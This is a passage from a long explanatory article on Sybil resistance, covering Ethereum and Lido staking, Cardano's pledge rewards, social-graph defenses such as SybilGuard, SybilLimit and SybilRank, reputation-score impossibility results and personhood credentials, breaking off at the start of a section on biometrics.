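Under proof of stake, participants gain influence in proportion to the tokens they lock up as a deposit, and they don't have to keep computing to retain it. On Ethereum, a participant deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and runs a validator. A validator is a program with its own signing key that proposes blocks and votes on blocks proposed by others. Its chance of proposing the next block is proportional to its deposit.

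The deposit also lets the network punish validators. If a validator provably breaks the rules, for example by signing two different blocks for the same turn, the network expels it and destroys part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing.

An owner of 320 ether has the same chance of proposing a block with ten validators as with one, because selection is proportional to stake. The network therefore doesn't need to detect which keys share an owner, but it gives the most influence to whoever has the most money. In November 2026, the company Bitmine held 4.9% of all ether and had staked most of it (Jones, 2026, *Bitmine’s ETH Treasury Hits 4.9% of Supply Amid Staking Risks*). Only staked ether gives influence, and about 36% of the supply was staked that month (EconoTimes, 2026, *Staked Ether (ETH) Reaches 36.32% of Supply in Latest Ethereum Reading*). If Bitmine staked all its ether, it would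 have more than 13% of the influence.

### Ethereum's ceiling of 32 ether

Until May 2025, Ethereum counted at most 32 ether per validator. Since 32 was also the minimum, someone with 3,200 ether ran 100 validators.

The ceiling was meant to limit the size of each validator, not to restrain rich owners. The Ethereum improvement proposal *EIP-7251* traces it to an earlier design that relied on small committees of validators, each with an honest majority. A single very large validator could have dominated its committee, so the designers wanted large owners to split their stake among validators on many committees.

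Ethereum later stopped relying on those committees, but the extra validators remained. In October 2023 the network had over 830,000 validators. Many were "redundant validators", meaning that a single entity controlled several of them under different keys, possibly on the same machine. The rest of the network had to process every validator's messages and signatures.

The ceiling also hurt small owners more than large ones. Someone with 40 ether could stake only 32, leaving a fifth of it idle. Someone with 32,040 ether could run 1,001 validators and would also have 8 ether left over, but this was only 0.025% of the total.

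Neuder, D’Amato and colleagues (2023), in *Increase the MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE*, proposed a higher ceiling so that large owners could combine their validators if they wished. The upgrade of May 2025 raised it to 2,048 ether and kept the minimum at 32. The later counts below come from The Defiant's *Ethereum Sees First Sustained Validator Exit Since Proof-of-Stake Shift*, The Block's *Ethereum staking sees institutional return as validator exit queue collapses* (2026) and Lido, a service that stakes ether for its customers:

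| Date | Active validators |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Over 830,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 999,203, about 10% below July |
| January 2026 | 975,088 |
| July 2026 | About 880,000 |
| After Lido's planned mergers | About 628,000 |

Part of the 2025 decline came from owners withdrawing their ether. But Everstake, a staking company, counted 16% fewer validators in May 2026 than before the upgrade, even though the total stake had grown by 4.7 million ether. Under the old ceiling, that growth would have required about 147,000 more validators, so owners must have merged many of theirs.

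Lido began a much larger merger in July 2026. According to The Defiant, it involves more than 265,000 validators run by only 34 operators, an average of about 7,800 each. The merger would cut the number of Ethereum validators by more than a quarter without reducing the number of operators. A contributor to *Simplified Active Validator Cap and Rotation Proposal* calculated that if every owner merged as far as possible, a million validators of 32 ether would become 15,625.

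Allowing larger validators meant changing other rules that had counted keys. Ethereum limits how fast validators can join and leave, and the upgrade based these limits on the amount of ether instead. Otherwise, an owner who merged 64 validators could have withdrawn 64 times as much ether from one place in the queue. Merging also increased the initial penalty for slashing, which was 1/32 of a validator's balance at the time of the proposal. A mistake with one key cost 1 ether if the owner had split the stake and 64 ether if the owner had merged it fully. One option in the proposal was to remove this penalty to encourage mergers.

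### Lido's vote on limiting itself

Lido pools its customers' ether and passes it to operators, who run the validators. In May 2022 it had 32.5% of all staked ether. Ethereum needs validators with two thirds of the stake to agree before it treats a block as final, so a group with more than a third can prevent this. Danny Ryan, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, called Lido's passing that level "a centralization attack," as Fortune (2022) reported, and suggested that Lido and similar services limit their own shares. Participants in the debate proposed limits of 15%, 22% and 33%, according to Lido's forum thread *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?*

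Holders of Lido's governance token, LDO, voted between 24 June and 1 July 2022 on whether to limit Lido's growth. After four days, more than 99% of the votes were against a limit, according to The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*. Token holders had a financial interest in Lido's growth, but they also had a serious argument that if Lido turned customers away, a centralized exchange such as Coinbase or Kraken might take them. One forum contributor suggested a limit that would lapse if any competitor exceeded it. Another thought an exchange was very unlikely to take over, and pointed out that Lido could reverse its decision.

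They also disagreed about whether Lido was one participant. The investor Adam Cochran said it arguably wasn't a staking entity, since it provided a standard service through separate operators (29 at the time). Ryan worried that LDO holders could order those operators to censor transactions and remove any that refused. If Ryan was right, the operators were normally separate but could act as one entity in a dispute.

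A limit on Lido alone would have been easy to get around, because the same operators could have run validators for another service. Lido has had more success limiting individual operators. After the network slashed 11 validators run by one operator in April 2023, Lido capped that operator at 5,800 validators, according to Goverland. Lido could do this because it had approved the operator and controlled how much of its customers' ether the operator received.

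Lido's share was still above 32% in November 2023, according to Unchained, but had fallen to 20.7% by June 2026. Four Pillars attributes the fall to faster growth elsewhere, particularly among investment funds and companies such as Bitmine that stake directly. Over the same four years, the ether staked through Lido rose from about 4.1 million to 8.6 million. Competition reduced Lido's share without any cap, though some of the competitors are very large.

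### Cardano's cap and the owner's pledge

Cardano, another proof-of-stake blockchain, caps the rewards of each stake pool. A pool has a leader, who runs the server, and members, who delegate their tokens to the pool. The leader takes an amount from the rewards for running costs, then a percentage of what remains. The leader and members share the rest in proportion to their stake.

In *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018) propose a scheme that has a target number of pools, *k*, and stops increasing a pool's rewards once it has 1/*k* of all stake. They designed it because simpler rules that look fairer led to centralization in their analysis. If *k* is 100 and a pool attracts 2% of the stake, it earns as if it had 1%. Its members then get about half as much per token as they would in a pool with 1%, so they have a reason to move.

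An operator can evade this cap by opening a second pool and inviting the surplus members to join it. To make this harder, the formula adds a bonus for the leader's own stake in the pool, known as the pledge. If a pool has a share σ of all stake, and λ of that belongs to the leader, its reward is proportional to

σ′ + α′λ, where σ′ = min(σ, 1/*k*)

The designers choose a number α that sets the size of the bonus. In a full pool, α′ equals α. In a smaller pool, α′ = α*k*(σ′ − λ(1 − *k*σ′)), which prevents a leader from collecting the whole bonus with a nearly empty pool. With *k* = 100, a leader who has 0.1% of all stake and no members gets a hundredth of the bonus the same pledge would earn in a full pool.

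Suppose α is 0.5 and the total reward available is 1.5 million tokens. A full pool then earns 10,000 tokens with no pledge, 10,500 if the leader pledges 0.1% of all stake, and 15,000 if the leader owns all the stake in it.

An operator who divides a 0.1% pledge between two full pools gets 10,250 for each. The two bonuses still total 500, so the formula doesn't directly penalize splitting. Competition for members deters it instead. If rival pools earn 10,500 and have the same costs, they can offer members more, and the operator's two pools may never fill. To match the rivals, the operator needs another 0.1% of all stake for the second pool.

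Brünjes and colleagues proved that the scheme has an equilibrium with exactly *k* pools of equal size, led by the participants with the highest potential profit. An operator who wants to lead several of these pools must invest resources in proportion to the number of pools, which Brünjes and colleagues consider arguably the best possible result when participants are anonymous.

However, low running costs can substitute for a pledge. In the example, an operator whose costs are 500 tokens lower per pool can compete with no pledge. A higher α makes this harder but pays rich leaders more per token. The designers have to choose between discouraging extra pools and treating leaders alike regardless of wealth.

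The equilibrium also doesn't guarantee *k* separate operators. Someone with 5% of all stake could fill five pools alone, and counting pools would miss this. *Balancing Participation and Decentralization in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (2024) dates the scheme's launch on Cardano to July 2020. It also describes work by Ovezik and Kiayias that measures decentralization by pool operators' stake as well as the number of pools.

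### The Sybil cost

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, asked whether any reward system could attract many participants and also give them roughly equal power. They call a system (*m*, ε, δ)-decentralized if it meets two conditions:

- At least *m* participants run nodes.
- The most powerful participant has at most 1 + ε times the power of the one at the δth percentile.

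A participant's power includes all the resources behind that participant's nodes, even resources that belong to other people. If *m* is 1,000, ε is 0.5 and δ is 10, for example, at least 1,000 participants must run nodes, and the most powerful can have at most 1.5 times the power of the one at the 10th percentile. Full decentralization means a very large *m* with ε and δ both zero, so that everyone has equal power.

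The answer depends on the Sybil cost, Kwon and colleagues' term for the extra cost when one participant runs several nodes instead of several participants running one each. Suppose each node costs $10. Five people with one node each pay $50 in total, and one person with five nodes also pays $50, so the Sybil cost is zero. It would still be zero if each node cost $1,000 or had to solve a puzzle to join. If each node after a person's first cost $30, the person with five would pay $130, and the Sybil cost would be $80. If one person could save money by sharing equipment among the nodes, as in Maleki and colleagues' model, the Sybil cost would be negative.

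With a high enough Sybil cost, full decentralization is possible. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, each node's chance of earning the reward is proportional to the square root of its resources. A node with 100 units has ten times the chance of a node with one unit, but the smaller node earns ten times as much per unit. If both reinvest their earnings at the same rate, the smaller one gradually catches up. The Sybil cost keeps the larger node's owner from splitting its resources among many small nodes to earn more per unit.

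Without a Sybil cost, the owner would split their resources among several nodes. The designers could reduce the total reward as the number of nodes grows, but participants would then gain by combining into fewer nodes. The only rules that avoid both problems pay in proportion to resources, much as in Chen and colleagues' theorem. The resources of rich and poor participants then grow at the same average rate, and the gap between them closes only if the poor are extremely lucky.

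Kwon and colleagues estimated that if the participant at a chosen percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's resources, the chance that the two will ever be equal is below about one in 100,000. This assumes that a single reward could increase the richest participant's resources by as much as a tenth. In the Bitcoin mining pool they examined, the median miner had less than a 15,000th of the largest miner's computing power, and a block reward would have increased the largest miner's power by less than a thousandth.

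"Impossibility" in the paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, because the theorem gives a very small probability rather than zero. The definition is also demanding, since a network of 1,000 independent participants, none with more than 2% of the power, could fail it badly and still be hard to attack. The result is strongest as an argument against expecting rewards alone to equalize power among anonymous participants.

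### Block producers in 2018

Kwon and colleagues also examined the 100 largest cryptocurrencies of September 2018. They counted the addresses that produced recent blocks before 15 October of that year, using 10,000 blocks for most networks and 100,000 for those with delegated proof of stake. In that system, token holders elect a fixed number of delegates, who take turns adding blocks for equal rewards. These are some of the results:

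| Network | Method in 2018 | Addresses producing blocks | Addresses producing half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Proof of work | 62 | 4 |
| Ethereum | Proof of work | 65 | 3 |
| Tezos | Proof of stake | 245 | 9 |
| Nxt | Proof of stake | 165 | 2 |
| Qtum | Proof of stake | 1,853 | 32 |
| Lisk | Delegated proof of stake | 101 | 51 |
| GXChain | Delegated proof of stake | 21 | 10 |

The figures describe the networks as they were then, and Ethereum has since switched from proof of work to proof of stake. The figures may also overstate how decentralized the networks were, because one participant can have several addresses.

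Delegated proof of stake looks the most equal in the table, but it rewards each elected place equally, which encourages a rich participant to take several. On GXChain, one account had created 16 of the 21 active delegates and another had created the other five. On Asch, 80 of the 87 active delegates had similar names, and groups of them had joined at the same time with money from the same address. All 80 later sent funds to a single address at almost the same moment. Kwon and colleagues inferred that one person or organization ran them. This is strong circumstantial evidence, but it doesn't identify the owner.

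EOS and TRON unofficially required candidates to publish a website and name their team members, which helped voters avoid electing the same party twice. Kwon and colleagues call this a partial Sybil cost, because a rich participant could still invent several teams. They knew of no way to impose a full Sybil cost without a trusted party to check identities.

### What a deposit costs

A refundable deposit costs its owner much less than the sum deposited. The minimum deposit for an Ethereum validator was worth about $66,000 on 10 November 2026, when the price of ether was $2,069.95. Stakers earned a gross yield of 2.63% a year in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). An owner who could earn 5% elsewhere would therefore give up about $1,600 a year, not counting the cost of running the validator or the risk that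 ether loses value.

A website could use the same method with smaller sums. If it required a $100 deposit per account and returned the money after a month, each account would cost about 42 cents in lost interest at 5% a year. An attacker with $100,000 could hold 1,000 accounts at once for about $420 a month, while an honest person who couldn't spare $100 couldn't open even one. The deposit has to stay locked for as long as the account has influence. If the website returned it after an hour, the attacker could use the same $100 for 24 accounts a day.

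The threat of forfeiture makes a deposit more expensive for attackers only if someone can prove misconduct. A validator that signs two conflicting blocks leaves proof that anyone can check. Ethereum's rules, however, allow one person to own two validators. A website may forbid second accounts, but two deposits from one person look the same as deposits from two people.

Forfeiture also deters operators less when they stake other people's money. Lido used to rely on the reputations of the 34 operators who handle most of its customers' ether, and expected them to compensate customers for losses. Since July 2026 it has required them to post some of their own ether, which it can seize, as The Block's *Lido begins consolidating $16 billion worth of staked ETH* (2026) reports.

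Getting the deposit back can take time as well. *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* (Thompson, 2026) reports that more than $2 billion in ether was waiting to leave Ethereum's validators in October 2026, after the wallet company MetaMask began precautionary withdrawals. That July, new validators had to wait more than 40 days to start, and their deposits earned nothing in the meantime. These delays would slow an attacker who wants thousands of identities quickly, but they also affect people who need their money back for an emergency.

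A large deposit mainly excludes people with little money. An early proposal for Ethereum would have set the minimum at 1,500 ether, worth more than $370,000 when Brünjes and colleagues wrote. But they warned that a very low minimum might let a small amount of stake control the system. *EIP-7251 FAQ* suggests that having fewer validators to process could eventually allow a minimum below 32 ether.

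For now, people with too little ether to run their own validator can use a service such as Lido, but then someone else runs the validator and casts its votes. Lido also lets small operators run validators with mostly customers' ether. About 335 of them held more than 770,000 ether in July 2026, or roughly 2,300 each. Groups of independent operators whom Lido has identified need a bond of only 0.5 to 1.5 ether per validator key. If Lido approves each person only once, anyone who wants a second place has to join on less favorable terms, which makes a Sybil attack slightly more expensive. But this requires Lido to assess the applicants.

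## Social graphs and reputation

Deposits and puzzles make an attacker spend money or computation on false identities. Other defenses rely on trust between people, which is harder to fake. An attacker can create 10,000 accounts and link them to one another in any pattern, but each link to an honest person requires that person's agreement.

A social graph links the accounts of people who know each other. An attack edge is a link between an honest participant's account and one run by the attacker. If 10,000 false accounts have only 20 attack edges, removing those 20 links would cut the false accounts off from the rest of the network. A group of 10,000 honest accounts would normally have far more links to the rest of the network.

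The defenses detect this bottleneck with random walks, which move from account to account by following a randomly chosen link at each step. A network is fast mixing if a short walk is about equally likely to end on any link, wherever it began. The length of a short walk grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts, so a million accounts might need 10 or 20 steps. If honest people form a fast-mixing network, a short walk from one of them can end at almost any other but rarely crosses one of the few attack edges.

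### SybilGuard's random routes

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this idea into a protocol that needs neither an authority nor a map of the whole network. Each pair of friends agrees on a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. If Alice befriends an attacker, she treats every message that uses their shared key as coming over one link, so the attacker can't turn one friendship into many attack edges.

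The protocol works as follows:

1. Each account makes a fixed, random routing table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing link and uses no outgoing link twice.
2. Each account sends its public key along a route of *w* steps in every direction in which it has a link. The accounts on the route record the key and how many steps it has traveled.
3. An account that wants to check another, the suspect, compares its own routes with the suspect's. Where two routes cross, it asks the account at the crossing whether the suspect's key is on record.
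4. It accepts the suspect if at least half of its own routes have a crossing that confirms the key.

Routes from two honest accounts are likely to cross for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group are likely to share a birthday. In a simulated network of one million accounts, routes of 1,906 steps crossed for 95% of pairs.

The fixed routing tables limit how many keys the attacker can register. Two routes that enter an honest account over the same link also leave it over the same link, so all routes that cross a given attack edge follow the same path through the honest part of the network. They differ only in how many steps they have already taken, and each account on the path keeps only one key per step number. With routes of 1,906 steps, the attacker can register at most 1,906 keys per attack edge, however many false accounts it creates.

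SybilGuard's guarantee still allows many false identities. About 525 attack edges would let in as many false identities as there are honest ones. In simulations with 2,500 attack edges, the guarantee held for 99.8% of honest accounts but allowed nearly 4.8 million false identities.

SybilGuard is more useful for storing copies of a file. It groups accepted identities by where their routes meet the verifier's, and the number of groups containing false identities cannot exceed the number of attack edges. If there are at most 20 attack edges, a user who stores the file with 21 groups has at least one copy with an honest identity. Like Bazzi and Konjevod's distance test, this works without finding out which identities are false.

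### SybilLimit's tighter bound

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long routes with thousands of short ones. In a test with a million accounts, each account used 10,000 routes of 10 steps and registered its key only at the last link of each. A verifier accepts a suspect if a route from each ends on the same link and the suspect's key is registered there.

Short routes are less likely to cross an attack edge, but some of the 10,000 will. The attacker could then create any number of matches at the ends of those routes. To guard against this, the verifier counts how many suspects it has admitted through the last link of each route, and stops using a link when its count is far above the average.

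SybilLimit accepted about 10 false identities per attack edge in this network. The table multiplies the two protocols' figures by the number of attack edges:

| Attack edges among one million honest accounts | False identities under SybilGuard | False identities under SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 190,600 | About 1,000 |
| 500 | 953,000 | About 5,000 |
| 10,000 | About 19 million | About 100,000 |
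| 50,000 | No limit | About 500,000 |
| 100,000 | No limit | About 1 million |

SybilGuard's bound fails at about 15,000 attack edges because too many of the protocol's long routes enter the attacker's part of the network. Its bound per attack edge grows roughly with the square root of the number of honest accounts, while SybilLimit's grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Yu and colleagues also proved that no protocol based only on mixing can do much better. An attacker can attach a cluster of five false accounts, for example, to each attack edge without noticeably slowing the network's mixing. The protocol can't distinguish these accounts from honest ones, so it can't enforce one identity per person. If each attack edge admits 10 identities, someone with 20 honest friends could hold 200 accounts, and with 100 free requests per account would get 20,000. This limit is still better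 than the vouching in Douceur's proof, where a few accepted accomplices could admit any number of identities.

### SybilInfer and SybilRank

SybilInfer, which Danezis and Mittal introduced in 2009, uses random walks to estimate how likely each account is to be honest. It has no proven limit on its errors. In *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues simulated an attack on a sample of 10,000 Facebook users and found that SybilInfer's accuracy fell sharply at about 500 attack edges.

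Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for a company that can see its whole social graph. The company gives "trust" to a few accounts that its staff have checked. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The program stops after a few rounds, before the trust has spread evenly, and divides each account's trust by its number of friends to get a score. The accounts with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

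In a small example, one attack edge joins five honest accounts to four false ones, and two of the honest accounts start with 324 units of trust each. After four rounds, the honest accounts together have 550 of the 648 units. Every honest account has at least 30 units per friend, while no false account has more than 18. If the program kept running, every account would end up with 27 units per friend, and the scores would no longer distinguish honest accounts from false ones.

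Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on an August 2011 snapshot of Tuenti, then Spain's leading social network, which had about 11 million users and 1.4 billion links. Tuenti employed 14 people to review accounts that users had reported, but only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. The researchers checked 2,000 accounts at the bottom of SybilRank's list, and all were fake. They then sampled 100 accounts from each successive group of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Higher in the list, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real users.

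At 350 reviews an hour, Tuenti's staff could check the 200,000 accounts SybilRank ranked lowest in about 570 hours and find some 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours. This is strong evidence that SybilRank helped reviewers decide where to look. But automatically deleting all 200,000 accounts would have removed about 20,000 real users. The researchers couldn't publish their estimate of how many fake accounts SybilRank missed because it was confidential.

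### Do honest people form one fast-mixing network?

SybilLimit tested the fast-mixing assumption on real networks. Routes of 10 steps were enough on Friendster and LiveJournal, two social networks with about 900,000 accounts each. A network of researchers who had written papers together needed 15 steps, and each attack edge let in about 20 false identities instead of 10.

However, they had first removed accounts with fewer than five links. In *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs*, Mohaisen, Yun and Kim found that social networks mix more slowly than the designers of these defenses had expected. *SoK*, a survey of these defenses by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, reports that Mohaisen's group also noticed that removing poorly connected accounts speeds up mixing but can discard much of the network. The same step removed 36% of the accounts in a Facebook sample and 86% in a network of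 Wikipedia editors. The protocol treats the removed accounts as false, although they may belong to honest people.

Slow mixing may also be hard to avoid in networks where links show real trust. *Keep your friends close* found that networks based on coauthorship or intensive interaction mix more slowly than those with less meaningful links. Counting only close relationships makes attack edges harder to get, but the defense then has more difficulty recognizing honest strangers.

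People form communities. Suppose two towns have many friendships within each town but only 20 between them. To someone in the first town, the second looks much like a cluster of false accounts with 20 attack edges. Alvisi and colleagues cite a study by Viswanath and colleagues, which found that SybilLimit and similar protocols in effect detect the community around the verifier. An ordinary community-detection program did about as well in the study's tests.

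Such a program may still be a poor defense. Alvisi and colleagues showed that an attacker with only two attack edges could make one of these programs admit an unlimited chain of false accounts. The program adds whichever neighboring account leaves its group with the fewest outside links for its size, and the attacker can arrange the chain so that this is always the next false account.

### Defending a neighborhood

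Alvisi and colleagues concluded that social-graph defenses should be used to give each honest user a list of the most trustworthy accounts nearby in the graph, rather than to classify everyone. Such a list would be enough to choose 100 computers to store a backup, for example, but not to count a whole country's votes.

Alvisi and colleagues recommended an algorithm that starts many random walks from one honest account. At every step, each walk has a small chance of returning to the start, so it mostly visits the surrounding community. The algorithm ranks accounts by how often the walks visit them, divided by their number of links. They proved that if a community mixes quickly and has few links to the outside, almost any member can obtain a list with as many accounts as the community, almost all of them members. The community itself has to be honest, and a few members, such as those next to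 attack edges, may get bad lists.

In tests on the Facebook sample, the algorithm performed about as well with attack edges at 5% of honest links as SybilLimit did with them at 1%. It also didn't need to remove poorly connected accounts first.

### When false accounts make real friends

Both the global and the local methods assume that attack edges are scarce. In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), Yang and colleagues found that this assumption failed on Renren, a Chinese social network, where most false accounts had many links to real users and none to one another. A minority did link to one another, but none of their clusters met the requirements of the existing community-based methods.

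Alvisi and colleagues simulated a similar attack on their Facebook sample. They measured how often each method ranked a random honest account above a random false one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 45% for SybilLimit, 44% for SybilGuard and 37% for the neighborhood algorithm.

Part of the difference between Renren and Tuenti probably comes from how people joined. Tuenti required an invitation, so every fake account had at least one link, to its inviter. About 70% of the fake accounts that Yang and colleagues detected on Renren had no links to other fakes.

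Yang and colleagues used a much simpler test on Renren, flagging an account if users accepted fewer than half of its friend requests and almost none of its friends were connected to one another. This caught more than 98% of false accounts and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of honest ones, although 0.5% of Renren's 120 million users would be 600,000 people.

The attacker can pass the first part of the test by having false accounts accept one another's requests. Suppose real users accept 10% of requests. An account that sends them 100 requests gets 10 friends, and needs 80 acceptances from false accounts to raise its acceptance rate to 50%. Those links between false accounts create the kind of cluster that SybilRank can detect, so the two defenses work better together. But if real users accept 40% of requests, the account needs only 20 acceptances from false accounts, and if they accept 50%,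 it needs none.

*Íntegro* (2015) also starts from the observation that attackers can befriend many real users with simple social tricks. It predicts which users are likely to accept attackers' friend requests and gives those users' links less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that in a later test on Tuenti, Íntegro's precision was up to ten times SybilRank's. Because SybilRank had already reached about 90% precision at the bottom of its 2011 list, the largest gains must come from another part of the ranking or from changes in the network. Íntegro needs only a prediction that is better than chance, but its advantage would shrink if almost any user might accept a fake friend request.

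AI models make that more likely. The Renren and Tuenti data were collected before a program could hold a convincing conversation with each person it approached. An attacker can now automate much of the work of making friends, including remembering what someone said last week. Acceptance rates from 2011 are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to accounts run by current AI models.

SybilLimit admits at most about 10 false identities per attack edge. Suppose an attacker runs 1,000 AI accounts and each makes 100 real friends. Those 100,000 attack edges would allow up to about a million false identities, as many as the honest ones in a network of one million. The bound would still hold, but it would no longer protect a vote. To make that many friends, the attacker would have to send a million requests if people accept one in ten, or 200,000 if they accept half.

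Counting only friends who have met in person would make attack edges hard to create again, since an AI account would need a human accomplice for each meeting. It would also leave many honest people with too few links, and the network would probably mix more slowly.

### Why a public reputation score is vulnerable

Reputation systems give each identity a score instead of accepting or rejecting it. Participants rate one another, or record who has helped whom, and a formula calculates everyone's score from the resulting graph. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric formula is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones that never rank anyone above anyone else. A formula is symmetric if scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are.

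The proof works by copying the graph. Suppose Ann has a higher score than Max. Max creates a false identity for every participant, including Ann and himself, and has these identities rate one another as the originals do. He needs no ratings from honest participants to do this. The graph now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric formula has to give Ann and her copy the same score, because nothing in the pattern of links distinguishes them. Max controls the copy, so he now has an identity that ranks as high as Ann.

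PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, is vulnerable to false accounts when applied to a social network because it uses a random walk that sometimes jumps to a random page. In a network where nine in ten accounts are false, nine in ten of these jumps would land on a false account. SybilRank avoids this problem because its walks never make such jumps.

### Measuring trust from one person's position

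Copying the graph doesn't work if scores depend on who is asking. Ben, an honest user, can follow a chain of ratings from himself to Ann, but no chain leads from him to her copy. SybilGuard uses the same asymmetry, since each verifier starts its routes from its own account.

Cheng and Friedman describe conditions under which scores based on paths or flows from an observer are Sybil-proof. One such score is the maximum flow, which treats each rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. Suppose the pipe from Ben to Carla has a capacity of 5, and the pipe from Carla to Max has a capacity of 3. Ben's score for Max is 3, the most that can flow from Ben to Max. Max can create 100 identities and connect them with pipes of capacity 1,000, but any flow from Ben still has to pass through the pipe from Carla to Max, so none of the identities can score more than 3.

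However, a Sybil-proof score doesn't make a per-identity limit Sybil-proof, because each of the 100 identities can score 3 if Ben calculates their scores separately. A system that gave every identity with a score of 3 its own quota would give Max 100 quotas. To prevent this, it would have to calculate the flow to all the identities at once, which would limit their combined score to 3.

Maximum flow also doesn't stop people from improving their rank by withholding trust. Suppose Dan gets 2 units directly from Carla and 3 through Max, for a score of 5. If Max withdraws his rating of Dan, Dan's score falls to 2 and Max overtakes him without any false identities.

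Whether such results carry over to systems that track work, such as file-sharing networks, depends on how a successful attack is defined. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that a reputation system that meets three particular requirements can't prevent strongly beneficial Sybil attacks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that their result no longer holds under stricter definitions of an attacker's benefit, and proposes a minimal set of requirements for resisting these attacks.

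Because scores depend on the observer, there is no single public ranking. Two honest people may score Max differently, and a newcomer whom nobody has rated gets zero from everyone. An operator can produce one ranking by choosing common starting points. The Tuenti test, for example, started from accounts that had passed a manual check of about 100 users spread across the network's large communities. Everyone who uses such a ranking has to trust the operator's choice of starting points, and the same would be true of a public registry of AI agents' reputations.

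## Personhood credentials

A social graph shows who trusts an account's owner, but not whether the owner has a second account with different friends. A personhood credential is a digital credential that addresses this by showing that its holder is a real person with only one credential from its issuer, without revealing who the person is. The issuer, such as a government or a company, checks each applicant, and the holder can then use the credential at many services. This approach needs the kind of authority that Douceur's proof excluded, but cryptography can limit how much the authority learns.

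Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements:

- Credential limits: an issuer gives each person at most one credential. It checks for earlier credentials at enrolment, and uses expiry dates or repeated checks to make it harder for anyone but the original holder to use one.
- Unlinkable pseudonymity: the holder appears at each service under a different pseudonym. The services and the issuer can't connect those pseudonyms, even if they combine their records.

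Giving each person a single public ID number would enforce the credential limit, but any two services could compare records and track a person across both. Letting people create pseudonyms freely would protect their privacy but enforce no limit.

### From enrolment to a second sign-up

Adler and colleagues sketch one way to meet both requirements. Suppose Ann wants to join a forum that allows one account per person:

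1. Ann shows the issuer that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example with a passport.
2. Her phone generates a key pair and keeps the private key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. It can record that someone has used her passport number without recording which key she added.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone proves that it has the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
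4. The phone also combines her private key with the forum's name to calculate a number called a nullifier. This is her pseudonym at the forum, which stores it.
5. If she tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same number, and the forum turns her away.

Step 3 uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is color-blind, that one ball is red and another is green. Ben holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colors differ, but he hasn't learned which ball is red. In step 3, Ann's phone proves a statement about keys,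 and can usually do so in a single message.

The proof also has to show that the phone calculated the nullifier correctly, or Ann could send a random number each time. Nobody can work backward from the nullifier to her private key. A shop's name produces a different nullifier, so the shop and the forum can't match their records. The issuer can't calculate either nullifier because it doesn't have her private key.

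This protects only the credential. The forum and the shop may still recognize Ann by her network address, her browser or an email address she gives to both. If the issuer has enrolled only five people, proving that she is enrolled also narrows her identity to those five.

### Ways to check that an applicant is new

Cryptography can stop a person from using one credential twice, but the issuer must ensure that nobody gets two. Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed doing this with "pseudonym parties" in 2008. Everyone who wants a credential goes to one of several venues at the same time. The organizers close the doors at a set hour and give one credential to each person who leaves. Nobody can be in two places at once, so the organizers don't need names or documents. Douceur's rule that a tester must examine all identities simultaneously works better for people than for computers.

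In *Proof-of-Personhood* (2017), Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues proposed PoPCoin, a cryptocurrency that would rely on verified people instead of computing power or deposits. Ford argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) that people should have digital rights simply because they are people, whether or not they can prove a particular identity. People have to keep attending pseudonym parties, which is hard for anyone who is ill, works shifts or lives far away. The organizers could also issue credentials to people who never came, so each venue needs observers.

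State documents require less effort because governments have already checked people's identities. Private issuers can use them too, since many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data that they can verify. But some people have two passports, and a selfie with a driver's license is weak evidence because AI tools can now fake it.

Another method is to have existing members vouch for newcomers. Proof of Humanity, a blockchain project, requires each applicant to submit a video, pay a refundable deposit and have at least one member vouch for them. Other members then have several days to challenge the application. The project had about 17,000 members in 2022. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) reviews such systems as alternatives to credentials that depend on central institutions such as national ID offices. Vouching is better at showing that an applicant exists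 than that the applicant hasn't already registered. Ann's colleagues could honestly vouch for her under one pseudonym, and her neighbors could do the same under another.

### False matches among millions

Biometric systems measure part of the body, such as the iris, and compare the result with those of everyone already enrolled. They can measure almost anyone, including people without documents or well-connected friends. But as the system grows, each new person must be compared with more people, and each comparison could mistake one person for another.

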